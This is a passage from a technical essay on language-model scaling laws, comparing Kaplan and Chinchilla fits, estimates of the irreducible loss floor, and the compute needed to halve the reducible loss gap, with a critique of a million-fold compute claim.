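Including or excluding the five outliers affects γ more than it affects the allocation. When Besiroglu and colleagues included them, β rose to 0.45 and its standard error nearly tripled. Those coefficients give γ ≈ 0.196. Excluding the five runs seems right here, since nobody would choose to train a large model on so little text per parameter, but it is uncomfortable that 2% of the runs can change γ by about 10%.

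### Deriving the compute exponent

At the best split of a fixed budget, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

Substituting this N into A/N^α gives a term proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term shrinks at the same rate, so the whole gap does too, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

Halving the parameter term requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α), and halving the data term requires multiplying D by 2^(1/β). Compute is proportional to the product of N and D, so halving both terms multiplies compute by 2^(1/α + 1/β). The compute exponent γ therefore satisfies 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. It is always smaller than both α and β, because reducing the gap requires increasing both N and D.

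The rounded Chinchilla coefficients give γ = 0.34 × 0.28/0.62 = 0.154. The unrounded ones give 0.3392 × 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.155, and the corrected ones give 0.3478 × 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.178. The reported error in a suggests that the errors in α and β are nearly independent. If they are independent, the standard error of the corrected γ is about 0.007.

Hoffmann and colleagues note that, in theory, the parameter term should shrink as N^(−1/2) for simple two-layer networks, and the usual training methods can't make the data term shrink faster than D^(−1/2). If language models achieved both rates, γ would be 0.25 and each halving of the gap would take 16 times the compute. The fitted exponents are well below 1/2.

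At 10^27 FLOP, the two sets of coefficients lead to quite different runs:

| Compute-optimal run of 10^27 FLOP | Original coefficients, unrounded | Corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Training tokens | 137 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 113 | 15 |
| Gap (nats per token) | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Total loss (nats per token) | 1.76 | 1.86 |

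The starting gap of 0.06 nats used for targets A, B and C lies between the two estimates. The corrected law gives a smaller gap but a higher total loss, because its floor is higher.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagree on model size

The difference between a = 0.73 and a = 0.50 matters a lot in practice. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a 10^27 FLOP run that split its compute as Kaplan recommended would have a gap of about 0.09 nats, more than twice the 0.042 nats achievable with the same compute.

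Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement about model size came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a warm-up and then lower it until the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so short runs stopped while the rate was still high and ended with a higher loss than they could have reached. Two later papers found that this explains little of the disagreement.

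In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference to Kaplan's leaving embedding parameters out of its model sizes. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models. By their formula, a model with one million non-embedding parameters has nearly five million embedding parameters, while a model with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters has about 54 million. Between these two sizes, the total parameter count grows 270-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 1,500-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

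To test this, Pearce and Song used the corrected Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes, then analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.78, or as C^0.74 with the original Chinchilla coefficients. So a law whose true exponent is close to 0.5 can produce a result like Kaplan's. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

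The same procedure roughly recovers Kaplan's exponent for the loss, 0.057. Pearce and Song fitted a formula without a floor to the artificial curves and got 0.069 with the corrected coefficients and 0.066 with the original ones. So the apparent conflict between 0.057 and 0.178 comes mostly from differences in what the two teams counted, the scale they worked at, and the formula they fitted.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then removed its peculiarities one at a time, in more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. It started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

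| Set-up | Exponent a on OpenWebText2 | Exponent a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's compute count left out this work, which is a small share of the total for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest ones.

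The warm-up distorted the results in another way. It lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model with a small budget should stop training at about that point or earlier, so the long warm-up made it need more text than it otherwise would. This effect shrank as budgets grew, so the best amount of text rose only slowly and most of the extra compute went to model size.

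Batch size mattered for a similar reason. With 524,000 tokens per update, the best small models received only a few hundred updates, probably too few to train well. Once Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, they matched Chinchilla's compute-allocation exponent without decaying the learning rate during training, although decay still reduced the loss.

The two explanations largely overlap, since the embeddings and the last layer both scale with the vocabulary and both dominate small models. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem, and the real models they trained were tiny. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, so their account is more complete. All these distortions shrink as models grow, so they are no reason to expect Kaplan's allocation to become correct at larger scale.

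Some disagreement remains about how much the best allocation depends on the data. Researchers at DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of the text more than once.

### Over-training changes the constant

Few developers train compute-optimal models. They often train a model smaller than the compute-optimal size on more text, which is called over-training, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If over-training changed γ, laws for compute-optimal runs would describe real models poorly.

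Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that over-training hardly changes how fast reducible loss falls with compute. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets of web text. For models trained at ratios from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, they plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes. Each ratio produced a straight line. The lines were nearly parallel, with higher lines for more over-training.

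The Chinchilla formula explains why. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter and suppose that α = β. Substituting N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6) gives

L = E + (u·M^γ + v·M^(−γ))·C^(−γ), with γ = α/2,

where u and v are constants. M appears only in the factor in front, so it affects the size of the gap at every budget but not the rate at which compute reduces it. Gadre and colleagues derive a similar result for α ≠ β.

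They also used the formula to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, based on five small runs that used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The larger model took 300 times as much compute as those five runs combined. That is an impressive extrapolation, but 10^27 FLOP is more than 100,000 times the compute used to train the larger model.

Over-training widens the gap only modestly. With γ = 0.178, using ten times the best number of tokens per parameter increases the gap by about 9%, which a developer could offset with 1.6 times the compute. At 32 times the best ratio, the gap is about 20% larger, and offsetting it takes 2.7 times the compute. Halving the gap, by comparison, takes 49 times the compute. Over-training could still mislead someone who compares successive models from the same company. If each model is more over-trained than the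 last, the gap will shrink more slowly with compute, and γ will look smaller than it is.

### Newer fits and a different formula

Adding A/N^α to B/D^β assumes that the benefit of more parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on the 404 existing runs of the Farseer grid, which range from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and on 134 new runs. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the range but off by up to several percent where models had far too much or too little data for their size. Increasing parameters and data together lowered the loss by more than the formula predicts.

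They therefore raise the sum to a power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Other values of k make the effects of size and data depend on each other, as they do in one of Kaplan's formulas. Adding this one coefficient reduced the average error on runs within the range from 0.77% to 0.41% on the Farseer grid and from 0.81% to 0.33% on the paper's own grid.

The results were less consistent for the largest runs, which exceeded the fitted range in both size and data. The error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own grid, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on Farseer. These errors are also percentages of the total loss. An error of 2.3% in a loss of 2 nats is 0.046 nats, as large as the gap that the corrected Chinchilla law predicts at 10^27 FLOP, so a formula can predict the total loss well and still estimate the gap poorly.

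The new formula has the same rule for splitting a budget, but its compute exponent is γ = k·αβ/(α + β). The slopes that Videau and colleagues measured on the Farseer grid give a rough estimate of γ. The benefit of adding a parameter fell as N^(−1.3) and grew as D^0.13, while the benefit of adding a token fell as D^(−1.3) and grew as N^0.07. Choosing α, β and k to match all four slopes gives α ≈ 0.37, β ≈ 0.43 and k ≈ 0.5, and so γ ≈ 0.10, though rounding in the published slopes could put γ anywhere from 0.08 to 0.13. An additive law fitted to the two −1.3 slopes would have α and β of about 0.3 and γ of about 0.15, but it could not match the other two slopes because it requires them to be zero.

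Porian and colleagues also got an exponent of about 0.1 when they fitted a law with a floor to their tuned runs. The law correctly predicted the result of a further run at 8 × 10^19 FLOP. However, their models were small and trained without learning-rate decay, and they found that decay helps more as compute increases. Their exponent is therefore probably too low for models trained in the usual way.

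In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Training compute depends on the number of these active parameters, which can be much smaller than the total, so a single N can't represent both. In 2022, Clark and colleagues fitted a law in which the loss depends on model size and the number of experts, the sub-networks that the model divides its tokens among. They found that adding experts helps less as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this analysis used a fixed number of training tokens and so may underestimate the benefit of adding experts. The law also has no term for data, so it gives no compute exponent.

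Applying a dense model's γ to a mixture-of-experts model assumes that experts reduce the gap by the same factor at every scale. If their advantage shrinks with scale, the gap would start smaller than a dense model's but close more slowly.

| Fit | Largest model fitted | Floor in the formula | Allocation exponent a | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.5 billion, without embeddings | No | 0.73 | 0.050, for the total loss |
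| Hoffmann and colleagues, parametric method | over 16 billion | Yes | 0.46 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same runs, partly recovered | Yes | 0.51 | 0.178 |
| Porian and colleagues | 901 million | Yes | 0.50 to 0.52 | about 0.10 |
| Videau and colleagues, estimated from slopes | 6.4 billion | Yes | about 0.54 | about 0.10 |
| Clark and colleagues, mixture of experts | – | – | None, tokens fixed | None, tokens fixed |

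Most fits with a floor imply that parameters and data should grow at similar rates, but their values of γ differ. The standard error of 0.007 for the corrected Chinchilla exponent covers only the uncertainty in fitting one formula to one set of runs. Differences between datasets, training methods and formulas are about ten times as large.

### A rule for choosing

A law used to estimate the compute needed to close the gap should have a floor and count all parameters and all compute. It should be fitted to runs with settings tuned for each model size, and it should have predicted the loss of much larger runs. Kaplan's law has no floor, leaves out some parameters and compute, and was fitted to runs whose settings were not tuned for each model size, so its exponent should not be used for the gap. A developer with a series of well-tuned runs on its own data should prefer a law fitted to those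 runs, because the floor and the coefficients depend on the text and the vocabulary.

For anyone else, the corrected Chinchilla law, with γ = 0.178, is the best starting point. Its coefficients and their errors are public, and it agrees with the other two Chinchilla methods on allocation. It also has the highest exponent in the table, so it is the most favourable to the claim that models will become effectively optimal. A target that is out of reach at 0.178 is further out of reach at 0.155 or 0.10, but one that looks within reach at 0.178 still needs checking at both lower values.

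The coefficients of a law belong together because E, A, B, α and β were fitted jointly, and an error in one can compensate for an error in another. Combining the floor from one paper with the exponents from another gives a curve that fits neither set of runs. Even rounding β to two decimal places was enough to make the original Chinchilla formula inaccurate.

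## Estimating the floor and tracing its error

Researchers can measure a model's loss on held-out text, but they have to estimate the floor. They either fit a scaling law with a constant term and extrapolate it to unlimited compute, or estimate the text's entropy using people or language models as predictors. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows Hoffmann and colleagues in treating the fitted constant as the entropy of natural text. Like Henighan and colleagues' interpretation, this assumes that scaling can remove every other error.

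The floor of a text cannot be higher than the lowest loss any model has achieved on it, but the only limit from below is zero.

### How the floor and the exponent trade off

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, an open family trained on 300 billion tokens. They modeled loss as a function of parameter count, first as a pure power law and then with a constant added. The constant reduced the mean squared error almost tenfold, but this is weak evidence by itself because an extra coefficient always improves a fit to six points. Adding the constant also nearly doubled the exponent, so the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on whether the fit includes it. Barkeshli and colleagues expect a similar correction to the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported from a fit without a constant.

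The constant in the Pythia fit includes both the floor and the extra loss from training on limited data. All six models trained on the same amount of text, so this extra loss stays the same as the models grow. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, it is 0.13 nats per token for models trained on 300 billion tokens.

Subtracting a floor that is too low distorts the exponent in the same way as plotting the total loss, but less. If the true gap is g and the floor is too low by δ, the slope on logarithmic axes is

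−γ·g/(g + δ)

instead of −γ. The error hardly shows while g is much larger than δ, but the line flattens as g shrinks. A floor that is too high has the opposite effect, making the line steeper until the supposed gap reaches zero.

Losses far above the floor give a fairly stable exponent but little information about where the floor is. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that read text one byte at a time. When they raised the assumed floor from 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte, the exponent for model size rose only from 0.187 to 0.199.

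The problem becomes serious when someone extrapolates. The corrected Chinchilla law gives losses of 3.03 and 2.22 nats for compute-optimal runs of 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the smallest and largest budgets in Hoffmann and colleagues' equal-compute comparison. A curve of the form E + K·C^(−γ) can pass through both points with any floor E below 2.22 nats if the exponent γ changes to match.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Exponent γ | Loss at the midpoint, 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | Gap at 10^27 FLOP | Total loss at 10^27 FLOP |
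|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 2.594 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1.693 | 0.151 | 2.532 | 0.077 | 1.77 |
| 1.760 | 0.164 | 2.524 | 0.057 | 1.82 |
| 1.817 | 0.178 | 2.516 | 0.042 | 1.86 |
| 1.880 | 0.197 | 2.505 | 0.028 | 1.91 |

With no floor, the curve nearly reproduces Kaplan's law, and with a floor of 1.693 it nearly reproduces Hoffmann and colleagues' original one.

At the midpoint, the curves with floors of 1.693 and 1.817 differ by only 0.016 nats, little more than the reading error in the recovered Chinchilla losses, so it takes many runs to tell such floors apart. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the coefficients were sensitive to the range of runs they included. When they replaced the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network that interpolates between the runs, they got a γ of 0.16, compared with 0.178 from the formula on the same data.

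### Comparing the floor's uncertainty with the gap

The original and corrected Chinchilla floors, 1.69 and 1.82 nats, differ by 0.124 nats before rounding. That is more than the reducible loss either law predicts at 10^27 FLOP, which is 0.071 nats under the original law and 0.042 under the corrected one.

Suppose a developer trains a 10^27 FLOP model on the same kind of text and measures a loss of 1.86 nats. The remaining gap is 0.043 nats with the corrected floor and 0.167 nats, about four times as large, with the original floor. Starting from the 2.22 nats of a 3 × 10^21 FLOP run, the developer has closed 89% of the gap to the corrected floor, or 68% of the gap to the original one. Target A, which is to close half the remaining gap, would be a loss of 1.84 nats with the corrected floor or 1.78 nats with the original.

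If the run instead reached 1.76 nats, as the original law predicts, the corrected floor would be wrong. One good model is thus enough to show that a floor is too high. It is much harder to show that a floor is too low, because a loss well above it could just mean that the model needs more training.

The higher floor is more credible, because the lower one comes from a fit that stopped early. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a million. But even the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is 70% of the gap it implies at 10^27 FLOP. That error is as large as the gap at target A, five times the gap at target B and 500 times the gap at target C, so a developer who reached target B could not tell from the loss.

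Part of the gap can be measured without knowing the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled the predictions of models that differ only in their random seed, which lowers the loss. The pooled predictor can't beat the floor either, so this reduction must be part of the individual models' gap. For three 9.7-billion-parameter models from Delphi, another open family, pooling lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, or by about 0.05 nats per token.

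This gives a lower limit on the gap, but probably a weak one, because pooling can't remove errors that all the models share. Even with the highest floor they consider plausible, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that a very large pool of such models would close only 14% of the gap.

### Estimates of the entropy of English

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English by having people read part of a passage and guess the next character. His estimate was about 1 bit per character, according to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026). Each character would carry 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, so his estimate implies that English is about 80% redundant.

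Multiplying bits per character by characters per token and by ln 2 (0.693) gives nats per token, which can be compared with a language model's loss. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.79 characters per token for the open model OLMo 2 on C4, a large collection of web pages. At that ratio, 1 bit per character is 3.3 nats per token, far above both Chinchilla floors. People are not ideal predictors, so estimates based on their guesses tend to be too high.

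Zhong and colleagues ran the same game with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 925 Reddit stories and got 2.56 nats per token. They consider this consistent with Shannon's estimate, since tokens average three to four characters.

They also made an estimate that does not use next-token probabilities. A language model divided each story into at most four coherent chunks, then repeated the process on each chunk until only single tokens remained. The chunk sizes resembled those from random division, and the entropy of random division into up to four parts is about 2.5 nats per token. This agrees with Llama's loss but doesn't locate the floor, because Llama's loss includes an unknown gap above the floor and the theory has no explicit model of word choice or syntax.

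Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.334 nats per byte. One byte is roughly one character in English, so this is about 0.48 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's estimate. The researchers extrapolated from five model families and estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte.

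The table converts these figures at 4.7 characters per token, except that the range for Llama uses Zhong and colleagues' three to four.

| Estimate | Text | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's human guessers | Printed English | about 1 | 3.3 |
| Loss of Llama-3.3-70B | Stories from Reddit | 0.9 to 1.2 | 2.56 |
| Floor of the corrected Chinchilla law | Chinchilla's training text | 0.56 | 1.82 |
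| Floor of the original Chinchilla law | Chinchilla's training text | 0.52 | 1.69 |
| Loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Web pages from 2026 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Floor extrapolated from five families | Web pages from 2026 | 0.46 | 1.49 |

A model's average uncertainty about the next token is not a reliable estimate of the entropy, even when it matches the model's loss. Scheibner and colleagues found a close match for three of their four models when the models had a long context, but they note that this does not prove the models are close to the true probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token. This model is perfectly calibrated, so its average uncertainty equals its loss, but both are higher than the entropy because it uses none of the information in the context.

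### Hilberg's hypothesis and the context window

Shannon thought that the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data also fit a continuing decline, in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. In the general form given by Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, the entropy of a text of t tokens is roughly

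H(t) ≈ h·t + A·t^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here h is the entropy rate, the entropy per token of an unlimited text. Dividing by t gives the average floor for a model whose context window holds T tokens:

E(T) ≈ h + A·T^(β−1).

The floor therefore falls toward h as the window grows, but reaches it only in the limit. Hilberg originally estimated β at 0.5 from contexts of up to 100 characters. Dębowski cites later estimates of about 0.8, obtained by compressing much larger collections of text in several languages. Doubling the window removes 29% of the floor's excess over h if β is 0.5, and 13% if it is 0.8.

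Dębowski uses an invented source of text to show how such a decline can arise. Each token names a numbered fact and gives its value, which was fixed by a single coin flip. The value is unpredictable the first time a fact appears and certain after that. A few facts appear often and most appear rarely, so repetition becomes more common as the text gets longer, but new facts keep appearing.

How far the floor can fall depends on the entropy rate, h. According to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023), researchers generally suppose that h is positive for natural language, but Hilberg proposed that it is zero. The paper constructs random sources for which h is zero, so the proposal is at least mathematically coherent. If the floor is 1.82 nats for some window and β is 0.8, doubling the window lowers the floor by 0.24 nats when h is zero, which is four times the starting gap of 0.06, but by only 0.03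 nats when h is 1.6 nats.

Scheibner and colleagues tested how far the decline continues, using four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On C4, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss also kept falling on Wikipedia but seemed to level off for poetry. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* reports that different network designs converge on the same curve as training data increases, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text.

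This evidence makes a single floor for all context lengths implausible, but it doesn't show that h is zero. The decline on C4 is much slower than short contexts would suggest, and it could still level off beyond 10,000 characters. The decline is also hard to measure precisely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise at long contexts at about 0.02 bits per character, or about 0.065 nats per token, which is slightly more than the starting gap.

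Scheibner and colleagues also followed one model through training. Its loss at short contexts soon neared its final value, while its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from long-range dependencies, where the floor is also least certain.

### Why floors from different studies are not comparable

Changing the text, the tokeniser or the context window can move the floor by more than the gap. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested five large models on two samples of English web text, one from 2019 and one from 2026. Every model had a lower loss on the newer sample, by 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte, even though the researchers had cleaned it to resemble the older one. This difference equals 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, at least five times the starting gap. Differences between genres can be even larger. Zhong and colleagues found the lowest entropy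 in children's stories and the highest in modern poetry.

The floor per token depends on the tokeniser, because tokenisers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. On the 2026 web text, a token averages 4.70 bytes for Pythia, 4.79 for the Qwen models and 4.92 for Delphi. A floor of 0.317 nats per byte is therefore 1.49, 1.52 or 1.56 nats per token, and the spread of 0.07 nats is again larger than the starting gap. Reporting the loss per byte avoids this problem.

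The context window is harder to correct for. Barkeshli and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a collection of educational web pages and estimated a floor of 3.18 nats per token with a context of 50 tokens. For the same collection, they estimated 2.80 nats with a context of 100 tokens. They also changed the training set-up and the fitting method, so the longer context may not explain the whole difference.

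These differences explain how DeepSeek's loss of about 1.57 nats per token can be lower than both Chinchilla floors without refuting either. The model may have had easier text or more context. The same caution applies to the laboratories' published losses, whose floors are unknown.

### How to report a range

Since no single value of the floor is reliable, it is better to report a range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a usable procedure, which works as follows for any set of runs:

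1. Use the same text and context window for every model, and measure the loss per byte.
2. Pick a candidate floor, refit all the other coefficients with that floor held fixed, and record the error of the fit.
3. Repeat this for many candidates and keep those that fit nearly as well as the best one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26% of the minimum, which corresponds to a nominal 95% range for their data.
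4. Discard any floor above the lowest loss that a model has achieved on the same text.
5. Calculate the gap, or whatever else depends on the floor, separately for each remaining candidate, always using the exponent fitted with that floor. Report the lowest and highest results.

Their fits allowed floors from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte, and DeepSeek's loss lowered the upper end to 0.334. The remaining range is about 0.35 nats per token wide, nearly six times the starting gap. They describe it as a sensitivity range rather than a full confidence interval because it leaves out errors such as those from the choice of passages and random seeds.

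The procedure can be applied roughly to the 10^27 FLOP run by moving the corrected Chinchilla floor two standard errors in each direction, which gives floors of 1.76 to 1.88 nats. Refitting the exponents as in the first table then gives a gap of 0.028 to 0.057 nats for this run, and including the original Chinchilla law raises the upper end to 0.071. The starting gap of 0.06 nats is therefore plausible but towards the high end. A measured loss below 1.88 nats on the same text would rule out the highest floors and therefore the smallest gaps.

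The assumed floor also affects the compute needed for targets A, B and C, because lowering it from 1.88 to 1.76 nats lowers the exponent from 0.197 to 0.164.

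## Computing what each halving of the gap costs

When the gap follows K·C^(−γ), halving it costs the same multiple of compute from any starting point. To find that multiple, m, set K·(mC)^(−γ) equal to half of K·C^(−γ). K and C cancel, which leaves m^(−γ) = 1/2, so

halving cost = m = 2^(1/γ).

The floor doesn't appear in this formula, although the fitted γ depends on it. Shrinking the gap by any other factor k takes k^(1/γ) times the compute, or log₁₀(k)/γ orders of magnitude. At γ = 0.178, one halving takes 49 times the compute and two take about 2,400 times, because the multiples compound. Cutting the gap to a tenth takes 3.3 halvings, and cutting it to a thousandth takes almost exactly ten. Doubling the compute removes about 12% of the gap, and a tenfold increase removes 34%.

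### The gap at 10^27 FLOP

The gaps already given for a run of 10^27 FLOP come from the best split of its budget, in which N × D equals C/6, or 1.67 × 10^26. With the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, the constant G is 0.1196 and the allocation exponent a is 0.5126, so the best number of parameters is

N = 0.1196 × (1.67 × 10^26)^0.5126 ≈ 3.3 × 10^12.

Dividing 1.67 × 10^26 by N gives D = 5.0 × 10^13 training tokens. Limited model size then adds 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.0213 nats to the loss and limited data adds 2,085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0203 nats, for a total gap of 0.042 nats per token.

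The same steps with the coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues give a larger gap, and the result depends slightly on rounding.

| Run of 10^27 FLOP | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent γ | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Parameters (trillions) | 0.93 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 178 | 137 | 50 |
| Size term (nats) | 0.0346 | 0.0324 | 0.0213 |
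| Data term (nats) | 0.0420 | 0.0385 | 0.0203 |
| Gap (nats per token) | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Halving cost | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times |

The printed exponents are still in use. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, for example, quotes 0.34 and 0.28 as the more reliable replacements for the early fits. With these values, each halving of the gap takes 91 times as much compute, and the gap is 0.077 nats. Both figures are close to the unrounded results but no better than them.

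### The cost of targets A, B and C

The next table gives the compute needed for each target, in orders of magnitude above 10^27 FLOP. It also shows how that amount changes if either exponent is wrong by 0.02, and includes results for an exponent of 0.10, which some newer fits suggest.

| Compute exponent γ | Halving cost | Target A (one half) | Target B (one tenth) | Target C (one thousandth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
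| 0.198 (corrected + 0.02) | 33 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 15.1 |
| 0.178 (corrected) | 49 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.158 (corrected − 0.02) | 80 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 0.175 (original + 0.02) | 53 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| 0.155 (original) | 88 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| 0.135 (original − 0.02) | 171 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| 0.100 (some newer fits) | 1,024 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |

Under the corrected law, reaching target A takes a run of 4.9 × 10^28 FLOP, target B 4.1 × 10^32 and target C 6.7 × 10^43. The figures are higher under the original law, at 8.8 × 10^28, 2.9 × 10^33 and 2.4 × 10^46.

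A small error in γ changes the compute estimate more for distant targets. The number of orders of magnitude is proportional to 1/γ, so an exponent that is 11% too high makes every entry in its row about 11% too low. Lowering the corrected exponent by 0.02 multiplies the compute for target A by 1.6, for target B by 5 and for target C by about 130. An error of 0.02 is nearly three times the standard error of the corrected exponent, but only a quarter of the distance between 0.178 and 0.10.

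The table defines each target as a fraction of the run's own gap. If the targets are instead fixed at 0.03, 0.006 and 0.00006 nats, based on a starting gap of 0.06, the two laws' compute estimates differ more, because under the corrected law the gap starts smaller and shrinks faster. Reaching 0.03 nats takes 6 times 10^27 FLOP under the corrected law and about 260 times under the original. Reaching 0.006 nats takes 4.7 orders of magnitude more than 10^27 FLOP under the corrected law and 6.9 under the original, and reaching 0.00006 nats takes 15.9 and 19.8.

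Halving the gap once doubles the amount of text an ideal judge needs to recognise the model. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on any test's advantage that is proportional to the square root of the gap, so halving that bound requires halving the gap twice, which takes about 2,400 times the compute.

Each target also implies a model size and an amount of training text. Under the corrected law, one halving multiplies the parameters by 7.3 and the tokens by 6.7. Target A requires a dense model of 24 trillion parameters trained on 335 trillion tokens. Target B requires 2.5 quadrillion parameters and 27 quadrillion tokens, and target C requires about 10^21 parameters and 8 × 10^21 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues worked in what they call the infinite data regime, where a run uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains, so D in their law counts only fresh text. Repeating text would not reduce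 the data term at the rate the formula gives.

### The claim that halving the loss takes a million times the compute

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a much higher figure for what sounds like the same thing. He calculated in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, that halving a language model's loss takes a million times as much compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described this as the compute needed to halve "the amount of this error that's remaining". He still used the figure in February 2026, expressed as 20 doublings of compute, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026).

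Ord takes the number from Kaplan and colleagues' chart of loss against compute, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats as compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 10^13 to 10^19 FLOP. Their formula gives a similar result. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to the total loss, and the formula includes no irreducible loss. The phrase "the error that's remaining" suggests the part that training could still remove, and halving that takes 49 to 88 times the compute under the Chinchilla fits.

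A million times the compute is too low an estimate for halving the total loss. If the floor is 1.82 nats, no amount of compute can halve a loss below 3.63 nats. Under the corrected law, compute-optimal runs pass that level at about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, thousands of times less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a second halving would take another million times the compute. On Kaplan's line, that second halving would bring the loss to 1.5 nats, below both Chinchilla floors, at about 10^25 FLOP. The corrected law gives 1.91 nats for the same compute.

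Subtracting a floor explains only part of the difference between a million and 49. If the corrected Chinchilla floor applied to Kaplan's text, Ord's two readings would correspond to gaps of 4.18 and 1.18 nats. The gap would have shrunk by a factor of 3.5 for a millionfold increase in compute, or about 2,000 times more compute per halving. The pace would also have improved, with the local exponent rising from 0.07 at the start to 0.13 at the end. The rest of the difference probably comes from the very small models at the left of the chart and from the way Kaplan and colleagues tuned their runs and counted compute.

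### Which of Ord's conclusions hold for the gap

Ord rightly warns that a straight line on logarithmic axes looks like steady progress, even though each equal step to the right multiplies the compute. He also points out that the axes of Kaplan's charts were stretched to make the lines run from corner to corner, so how steep the lines look is not informative.

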